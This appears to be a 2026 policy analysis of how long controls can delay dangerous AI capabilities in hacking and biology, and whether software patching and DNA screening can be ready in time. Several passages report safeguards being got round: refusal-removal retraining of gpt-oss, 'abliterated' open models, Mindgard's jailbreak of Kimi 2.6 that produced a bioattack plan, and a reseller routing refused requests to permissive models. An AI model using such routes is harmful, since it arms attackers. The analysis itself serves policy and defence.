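A developer that finishes an open-weight model can wait before publishing it, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. If h is the length of the wait and g the time until another developer publishes an equivalent, the delay for everyone else is

min(h, g)

Delaying an open-weight release by six months gains only two months if a competitor publishes a comparable model after two. A developer can't know in advance when that will happen, but it can estimate the timing from recent releases. A delay is likely to gain the most time when the model is far ahead of all other open models, which is also when the developer has the strongest commercial reason to publish. The delay hurts users who need to run a model privately, such as a hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company.

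Another option is to publish the model but keep hazardous material out of its training data. Developers use classifiers or lists of terms to find and remove hazardous documents, such as those about weapons, before training. In principle this is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never had. The Frontier Model Forum points out that much of the same material helps with vaccines or network defence, that a model can piece together harmful knowledge from harmless sources, and that a user can supply the missing information in a request or through further training.

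OpenAI's study gives a discouraging result for mild filtering. The company had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data hadn't been halved, in the same way to stop refusing requests. The two models then scored about equally on both biology and general tests. This doesn't show that thorough removal would fail, because half the material in those datasets remained. The researchers add that attackers may also gain little by restoring the missing half.

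There is still reason to expect filtering to work better for biology than for hacking. Hacking builds on ordinary programming ability, which developers want to keep in a general-purpose model. A model can also learn to hack by practising, as GLM-5.3 did, because a computer can check immediately whether an exploit worked. Checking a result in biology may take a laboratory and weeks of work, so a model depends more on what people have written. But this argument is based on how models learn the two skills, and the gpt-oss result is too mild a test to confirm it.

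Developers have also tried to remove knowledge after training, a method called unlearning. It would be much cheaper than training a filtered model from scratch, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that a modest amount of further training may restore what was removed. This is a serious weakness for open-weight models, because users can train them as they like.

### What export law can reach

An export control usually requires a company to get a licence before sending something abroad. In American law, it can also apply to giving a controlled item to a foreign national inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Both rules come too late once a developer has posted weights online. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control at that point but argues that export law can still work if it targets the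 right chokepoints.

The clearest chokepoint is the moment before a model's weights are published. A government could treat posting them as an export and require a licence for models that pass some threshold. America's January 2025 rule on AI exports controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration rescinded it that May. Requiring a licence to publish would also raise a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way.

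American law also has little power over foreign developers. Lawfare reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Just Security argues that controls on American open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of openness, and would do little about misuse within the United States.

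A second chokepoint is the companies that run open models for others. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people use a copy hosted on a cloud service. The host can monitor users and close their accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Another Lawfare essay mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Rules for hosts could delay novices and poorly funded groups, but any group that can buy or rent the hardware could run its own copy. Requiring hosts to watch for misuse would disrupt legitimate users much less than a complete ban on hosting Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute reports that by April 2026, Chinese laboratories' models accounted for more than 45 percent of weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models.

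China can control the first chokepoint for its own developers, and in October 2026 it proposed to do so. Draft rules from its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, would require a licence to export the weights of any model that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best on any of several measures, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). No Chinese model released by 20 October was thought to have reached the compute threshold, and only four had reached the parameter threshold. GLM-5.3, for example, has only about 700 billion parameters. The ranking rule would probably cover such a model, but rankings differ and developers can't easily know in advance where their models will place.

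The proposal looks partly like a nonproliferation measure, because the ministry cited attacks on critical infrastructure by non-state groups as one reason for the controls, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But ChinaTalk finds that the controls on leading models seem mainly intended to protect intellectual property. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports of open-source technology could get licences automatically. If officials approve nearly every release, the rule will delay very little. It might even speed up some releases, since companies have an incentive to publish before the final version takes effect.

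Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS, describes the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models. Such a shift could considerably delay the spread of a capability, at least until a developer outside China published an equivalent model.

American AI developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return for that protection, the Manhattan Institute would have them publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Cooperation might make copying harder, and hospitals and software companies would know roughly when to expect a capability to spread.

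The trade could also shorten the window, because the institute wants the models to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, and each successful release would probably raise the level of the best open model. The outcome would depend on whether the independent evaluators could stop a scheduled release and whether they tested for capabilities an attacker could add later. The institute concedes that the range of models that are both competitive and safe enough to publish is narrow. If Chinese open models keep improving, a model that beats them may eventually be too good at hacking to pass any serious safety test.

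The lengths of delay in the table are rough judgements, because nobody has measured most of them directly.

| Control | Actor delayed | Likely length of delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on closed models | Mostly novices and others without a good alternative | For hacking, up to about 4 to 7 months | Attackers can switch to an open model |
| Security of weights | States and criminal groups able to steal them; everyone, if the thief would publish | Unknown; at most until an equivalent appears | One successful theft is permanent |
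| Action against distillation | Rival developers, and people waiting for their open models | Disputed; perhaps from almost nothing to 7 months | Copying through many accounts and intermediaries |
| Testing before open release | Everyone who depends on open models, if a model fails | Weeks for the test; longer if the weights stay private | Developers outside the rule; later improvements |
| Voluntary delay of open release | Everyone who depends on open models | Two weeks for GLM-5.3; at most until a rival publishes | Competition |
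| Removing hazardous training data | Mostly novices seeking biological help | Unknown; probably little for hacking | Users can put knowledge back |
| Licences before publication | Everyone who depends on models from that country | Months if officials refuse licences, little if they approve automatically | Weights already public; developers elsewhere |
| Rules for companies that host open models | People who can't run a large model themselves | Unknown, and short for well-funded groups | Private hardware and foreign hosts |

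## Whether software defences can be ready in time

Trusted access is the clearest test so far of the argument for interim measures, because outsiders can count at least some of the fixes defenders make during the delay. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, defenders had access to Claude Mythos Preview for just under five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was about as good at building browser exploits.

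### Project Glasswing

At the launch on 7 April 2026, Anthropic named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations received the model, mostly in technology, cybersecurity and finance, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry and, according to Quartz (2026), committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, said people should prepare for such capabilities to be broadly available "in 6, 12, 24 months". The capability to develop browser exploits became broadly available in slightly less than six months.

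Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which often depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these, confirmed that 1,587 were real and agreed that 1,094 were serious. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic said the count was low because the usual 90-day repair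 period had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Time did not solve the problem. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, has followed the public ledger in which Anthropic records its open-source findings. These are his counts from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026):

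| | 8 September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings made public in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

Garrity considers this a staggering failure. The 217 fixes cover about 4 percent of the roughly 5,100 distinct flaws that the ledger lists as reported to maintainers, some of whom may have had only a few weeks to fix them. The fixes cover about 0.6 percent of all suspected flaws, but it is unfair to judge maintainers by that figure because nobody had told them about most of those flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

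The ledger also seems to miss many fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, points out that in September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. By November he had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws (CVEs) to Anthropic. Even if all of those have been fixed, they make up less than a tenth of what Anthropic had reported. So the open-source part of Glasswing had repaired a few hundred flaws by the time GLM-5.3 became available, and nobody had yet looked at thousands of suspected ones.

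These counts exclude the partners' repairs to their own products, where the programme did much better. According to Anthropic's update, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for a volunteer. Patching may depend more on who owns the code than on which model finds the flaws.

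False alarms make the maintainers' job harder. By November, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low in severity. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. In October, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This reduces the need for Anthropic's reviewers, who are in short supply, but leaves the checking to maintainers who were already short of time.

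The security expert Bruce Schneier complained after the May update that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason for some of the secrecy, because publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But outsiders cannot check how many of the partners' 10,000 reportedly serious findings were in fact serious, or how many the partners have fixed.

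Garrity adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and he doubts that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed. The low count is weaker evidence for his view than it seems, because attackers exploit few disclosed flaws in general. Microsoft has linked only about 2,000 of nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999 to real attacks, according to Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*. That is almost the same rate as two in 442, even though attackers have had much less time to use Anthropic's findings.

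### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative works with maintainers, researchers, technology companies and governments on flaws in widely used software. Its Daybreak programme gives approved customers models with stronger cybersecurity abilities than publicly available ones. In October OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak for organisations that protect essential services but have few security resources, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*.

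OpenAI set tighter limits on GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The model's success in AISI's Zero Energy test gives some idea of the capabilities OpenAI is withholding. Restricting such a model to a small group lowers the risk of a leak or a stolen account, but it also means fewer defenders can use it before an open equivalent arrives.

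The Daybreak subsidy is aimed at organisations that Glasswing mostly missed at first. But it pays for access to models, and a water company with one technician may already know of more flaws than that technician can fix.

### Who was left out

All eleven of Glasswing's named launch partners are based in the United States, and none is a hospital, a school or a utility. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the programme in June. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, which still left defenders in most of the world's countries without access. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the Dutch government had raised concerns in May about the model's ability to build complete attacks on its own.

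Foreign defenders with access, such as a hospital in Rotterdam or a bank in Nairobi, may also lose it through a government order they can do nothing about. Some users of Anthropic's models lost access after the American export order of June 2026.

Missing early access probably matters less to a hospital, which can install its suppliers' updates, than to the suppliers. A small European firm that makes software for patient records or water pumps gets no such help with its own code unless it has access or someone with access examines its products. Anthropic reduced the problem a little in May, when it let partners share findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers.

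### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

For a single flaw, the time that defenders need has four parts:

D = time to find it + time to write a fix + time to ship the fix + time to install it

AI has greatly shortened the time needed to find software flaws, and it is still improving. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again reported better results (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The American national database of software flaws added more than 17,000 entries a month in October and November 2026, about four times the 2025 average, according to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*.

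Writing a fix takes longer but is often manageable. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took an average of two weeks to patch, though that average presumably excludes flaws that are still unpatched.

Releasing a software patch can take longer than writing it because several companies may need to prepare at once. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes first. Some large companies now release many more patches than before. One Palo Alto Networks release included over five times as many as usual.

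Installing patches is the slowest step for many organisations. The rating agency Moody's found that half of the flaws attackers were known to be exploiting were still unpatched after 87 days (reported in Infosecurity Magazine, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Verizon puts the median patching time for such flaws at 43 days, but found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before (quoted in CyberScoop, *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*). The security firm Detectify scanned its customers' systems and found that public bodies resolved fewer serious flaws than any other sector it measured (reported in Help Net Security, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, 2026).

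| Systems or flaws | Measured installation time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Windows workstations | Median about 2 weeks | Microsoft, in Cybernews |
| Windows servers | Median more than a month | Microsoft, in Cybernews |
| Linux servers | Can be over 10 weeks | Microsoft, in Cybernews |
| Network appliances | Can be more than a year | Microsoft, in Cybernews |
| Flaws that attackers already use | Median 87 days | Moody's, in Infosecurity Magazine |
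| Flaws with no known attacks | Median 107 days | Moody's, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| Serious flaws in public bodies | 8.3 percent resolved within 90 days | Detectify, in Help Net Security |

The Moody's figures come from data collected in February 2026, before Glasswing, so patching may have sped up since. Repair times were already falling among customers of the security firm Synack, from an average of 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). But organisations that pay a firm to keep testing their systems probably make repairs faster than most.

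Detectify's result for public bodies is only a rough guide to schools and hospitals, many of which are private. But its chief executive, Rickard Carlsson, attributes the result to old systems, unclear ownership, slow purchasing, too few specialists and services that cannot go offline, and these reasons would apply to many schools and hospitals too. Installing updates quickly also has risks. IPinfo mentions that patching kept some systems from restarting in November, during a days-long outage of the NSA's internal network. A hospital worried about its ward computers has a sensible reason to test an update first.

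### A worked example

The PHP2Shell flaws, which Hacktron later used in its test of open and closed models, went through all four stages in 2026. They are in PHP, the language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains how they work. When a PHP process runs out of memory, it stops what it is doing and jumps to its clean-up code. If it was building a data structure, the half-finished data stays in memory, and the clean-up code treats it as complete. An attacker can exploit this with the right web request to run any code on the server.

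PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem for two years without treating it as urgent. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A researcher at security firm Wiz said that no attacker could have used the bug, "at least, not a human one". Then, according to The Vanguard's *PHP2Shell: AI made old PHP bugs exploitable*, researchers at the firm Calif built exploits in early August, partly using AI tools from Patch the Planet. The developers shipped a fix on 21 October, about two and a half months later.

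How quickly websites got the fix depended on who had to install it. IPinfo followed 87,865 websites that had not yet updated on 22 October. On networks where a hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 95.6 percent showed a fixed version within two days of the release. On cloud servers that owners have to update themselves, the figure was 12.5 percent after two days and 22.7 percent after two weeks.

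Suppose that defences are ready when 90 percent of servers have the fix. The managed sites got there in two days. For the others, the share without the fix fell from 87.5 to 77.3 percent in 12 days. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, then t days after the fix it would be

u(t) = 77.3% × (77.3 / 87.5)^((t − 14) / 12)

It would reach 10 percent after about 212 days, or seven months. This extrapolation is probably optimistic, because updates usually slow down after the first rush.

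We can compare D with W by measuring both from early August, when researchers with a closed model had a working exploit, and assuming that an open model able to do the same arrives four to seven months later.

| | Managed hosting | Servers updated by their owners |
|---|---|---|
| From exploit to shipped fix | 2.5 months | 2.5 months |
| From fix to 90 percent installed | 2 days | 7 months (extrapolated) |
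| D | 2.6 months | 9.5 months |
| Shortfall if W is 4 months | None | 5.5 months |
| Shortfall if W is 7 months | None | 2.5 months |

By the same extrapolation, about 56 percent of the owner-updated servers would still lack the fix after four months and 22 percent after seven. A longer window would therefore help these servers a good deal, but moving them to a host that installs updates automatically would help more, at least where the owner can do so.

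Some administrators cannot easily fix vulnerable versions of PHP. On 30 October, 29.6 million web services still reported a vulnerable version, and about 24 million of those ran versions that the PHP Foundation no longer maintains, according to Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026). The foundation made an exception and published fixes for three of these old versions, but administrators have to add them to the source code by hand. It published no fixes for PHP 7.3 or older. These counts are too high because some suppliers fix PHP without changing its version number, but nobody knows by how much.

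The window for PHP2Shell ended before any open model was known to have caught up. On 17 October, four days before the fix, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaw, and nobody has explained how the attacker learned of it. The technical details leaked on 20 October, forcing the developers to release the fix a day early (IBTimes UK, *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*). Cloudflare's chief executive said the company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions within a day (quoted in Richter, 2026, *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*). Governments and hospitals in Europe shut down websites. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution.

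Limiting access to models cannot prevent a leak of this kind, because dozens of people need to know about a serious flaw before the fix is ready. Each additional partner makes a leak a little more likely. But telling partners early also gave some protection. Cloudflare put firewall rules against the attack in place about nine hours before the announcement, including for its free customers.

### Whether a fix tells attackers where to look

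Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. AI makes this faster. SC Media's *In the AI era, the pre-patch window needs its own security playbook* reports that in May a team used Claude Code, Anthropic's publicly available programming tool, to examine a security update for Drupal, a system for running websites. The team had a working attack 51 minutes after the patch appeared, though a human had to help once. The column estimates that an expert without AI would have needed at least a couple of days.

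Estimates of how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its disclosure vary widely. For the third quarter of 2026, the security firm Rapid7 found an average of three days in a sample of 43 serious flaws, with 71 percent of exploitation starting within a week, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). Flashpoint, another security firm, put the average at 44 days for 2025, down from 745 in 2018, as TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* (2026) reports. Part of the difference may come from which flaws each firm tracks, and all such averages leave out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. But for flaws that attackers do exploit, even Flashpoint's 44 days is only half the median patching time that Moody's found.

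A published fix may temporarily make things worse for organisations that patch slowly. If publication reveals the flaw to everyone at once, it exposes every system that still lacks the fix. Without publication, all systems stay unpatched, but they are exposed only if attackers learn of the flaw some other way. On a given day, publishing is therefore safer on average if the share of systems still unpatched is smaller than the chance that attackers would have known about the flaw by then anyway. To use invented numbers, if 40 percent of systems are still unpatched after a month and attackers had a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw themselves, silence would have been safer that month. After a year, with 10 percent unpatched and a 60 percent chance of discovery, publishing would be far safer.

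As capable models spread, q rises and the case for keeping discoveries secret weakens. In the PHP case, Wiz found the flaws independently of Calif, and at least one attacker knew of them before the fix. Duplicates are also increasing rapidly in Anthropic's ledger, which suggests that different researchers are finding the same flaws. Defenders who keep a discovery secret for a year should expect somebody else to make it. The counterclaim therefore supports preparing firewall rules and automatic updates before publishing a fix, but it is a weak argument for withholding the fix altogether.

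A working exploit also doesn't guarantee widespread damage. Five days after the PHP fix, researchers had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses but no reliable mass exploitation, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. An attacker has to adapt the exploit to the exact version and build of PHP on each server. Entrevue later reported that hackers linked to China had taken over 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with another flaw. That is serious for the victims but far from the disaster many had expected. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8 percent of the attack reports it tracked.

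### What governments ordered in 2026

The main American order is Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA (2026), the federal cybersecurity agency, issued on 10 June, following an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It requires civilian agencies to judge each flaw by whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. If a flaw is bad on all four counts, agencies must fix it within three days, whereas earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that three of the four are enough to trigger the three-day deadline.

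The directive is meant to save time by letting agencies postpone less important fixes. At one agency that CISA examined, only 1 percent of flaws would need a fix within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update. Prioritising in this way seems a better response to large numbers of AI-discovered flaws than asking everyone to patch everything faster. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, said he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

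PHP2Shell was an early test for them. CISA added the flaws to its list on 26 October, and agencies had until 29 October to deal with them, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). There seems to be no public count of how many agencies met that deadline. The directive's new deadlines did not have to be fully in force until 7 December, 180 days after it was issued.

The order doesn't bind hospitals, schools, private utilities or state governments, though CISA encourages them to follow it. There is also little sign of new public money to help them install fixes. Anthropic's $100 million and OpenAI's $1 billion are private, and both pay for the use of AI models, which help most with finding flaws and writing fixes. A government that wanted to shorten D for a rural hospital would probably do better to pay for technicians, replacement equipment or a managed service that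 installs updates.

CISA must report on the directive's progress every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Agencies must also automatically send CISA the status of their flaws through a shared dashboard, so CISA should be able to publish patching times much more often.

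## Whether biological defences can be ready in time

In October 2026, hosting companies fixed the PHP flaws on most of their customers' websites within two days. Medical defences take longer. A new vaccine has to go through trials, manufacturing and distribution to clinics, and a country that wants ten million more respirators has to wait for manufacturers to make them. IFP points out that attackers mostly lack knowledge, while defenders mostly lack factories. This is a reason to fear AI more in biology than in software, because a model supplies the knowledge that attackers need.

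But biological attackers are slower too. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a mistake can set them back weeks, whereas a hacker whose exploit fails can try again in a minute. The time attackers need to put a new capability to use (A in the earlier formula) could be many months for a novice in biology, who may never succeed. A large trial has now tested how much AI changes that.

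### The trial of 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus, using a harmless one. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use a language model.

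The main outcome was success at all three central tasks. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that chance easily explains. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

With only nine successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant effect if AI truly doubled the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74, which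 would mean that AI reduces the chance of success, to 2.62.

Multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks, to get nearly 2.9, would overstate the effect, because a person who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the next with or without AI. In the same model, the effect on the whole three-task sequence is only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying that ratio to the 6.6 percent who succeeded without AI gives about 9 percent with AI, or between 5 and 16 percent across the interval.

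The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn ordinary students into competent virologists in two months. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The novices failed partly because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and better models should make fewer such errors. They probably also lacked practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that text did not. A model that made no errors would fix the first problem but only part of the second.

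The trial also left out the steps of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker could not skip. But AI users got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, so a longer trial might have found a larger difference. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, though running one would cost little compared with what is at stake in the decisions that depend on it.

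### What the developers concluded

Developers took precautions without waiting for trials of this kind. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections to keep the model from helping with weapons, which Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page calls a precautionary decision. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice.

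Under Anthropic's two thresholds, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare expertise needed to develop a new one. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Expert testers found that the model had trouble producing new ideas, sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made scientific errors that a user without expertise would miss.

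The first of these ratings is tentative. In its summary for Mythos 5.1, also from September, Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5.5 as having passed because the model is about as capable as earlier ones it had already treated that way. So the rating doesn't contradict the trial, and it isn't independent evidence that novices can now succeed.

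Anthropic's judgement that its models fall short of CB-2 carries more risk if it is wrong. In June the company said that the judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In an outside review of the public evidence for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out how much the finding depends on tests that take a lot of human work. These tests may be the best available, but they are slow to repeat for each new model.

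In October 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Haiku 5.5, its fast small model, as having reached CB-1, which is perhaps the most important of the ratings. The precaution had begun with the company's most capable model and spread to its smallest in 17 months, as one would expect from Toner's argument about fixed-capability targets. That is a bad sign for any plan that relies on the capability staying expensive.

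*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) notes that risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes, like the companies, now treat a major AI-enabled attack, including a biological one, as a credible concern.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. All were working scientists in regions Anthropic doesn't serve, or customers of resellers that hid where requests came from. The company doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. It checked 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

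Safeguards worked in only some of these cases. Classifiers restricted one researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Another user used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on a dangerous family of viruses in about an hour, and nothing blocked it, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

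Bans had little lasting effect on the best-organised group. Anthropic banned the accounts behind a reseller platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers also set it up so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. A closed model's safeguards may therefore add almost no delay for skilled people with institutional backing.

We can learn little from these cases about terrorists or lone novices, because the people involved already had training and laboratories. Anthropic says it doesn't take the cases as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude. It concludes from them that the most useful biological abilities should go only to verified users. That seems reasonable, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells verified access.

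None of this monitoring extends to open-weight models. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the term for models whose refusals have been removed. The security firm Mindgard spent a week getting around the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then produced a plan for a biological attack, among other things. That output doesn't show that the plan would work.

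### When the biological window closes

Whether biological defences can be ready in time depends on whether the precautions of 2025 were premature. If they were not, the models of May to July 2025 did give novices meaningful help. On Epoch AI's range of four to 14 months for the general gap between closed and open models, open models of similar ability would have appeared between September 2025 and September 2026, and the window for preparing defences would already have closed. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss supports this, because the retrained model roughly matched o3 in biology, and o3 was one of the models that Hong's participants used.

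Suppose instead that the models of September 2026 were the first to give meaningful help. With the same range of lags, open equivalents would arrive between January and November 2027. These dates are rough, because the lag in biology may differ from the general one. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, could shorten it. Anthropic reports from its own research that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data might lengthen the lag.

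The trial makes the second supposition look more likely, at least for novices. It is also the only one under which there is still time left to use, so the dates to compare with the defences are those from January to November 2027.

### Screening orders for DNA

Many biologists order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If a sequence looks dangerous, the company investigates the customer and the purpose of the order before deciding whether to fill it.

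For years, screening DNA orders was voluntary in the United States. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens, argues that the government should regulate his industry. He explains that screening costs money and delays orders, so a provider that skips it may win the customer. Regulation would help his business by binding less careful competitors, but his account of the incentives is still right, because an attacker needs only one careless provider.

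On 13 October 2026, the US federal standard for DNA screening was due to change from checking whether a sequence resembles a listed threat to checking what the sequence does (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*). This matters because AI can help design sequences that work like a known threat without looking like one. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not issued the guidance meant to make the standard workable.

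On 5 November the US government published a national screening policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays an account from the journal *Science*. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The rules phase in over 340 days, ending about 11 October 2027.

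Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but listed its gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT considers some of the key wording vague and notes that the policy covers only scientists with federal money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that it applies only within the United States and that people can obtain dangerous organisms in other ways. She also says that its only measure for machines already in laboratories is to encourage makers to buy them back. NIST is responsible for enforcement, and Stanford's Drew Endy doubts that the agency will get the money in time for all its work.

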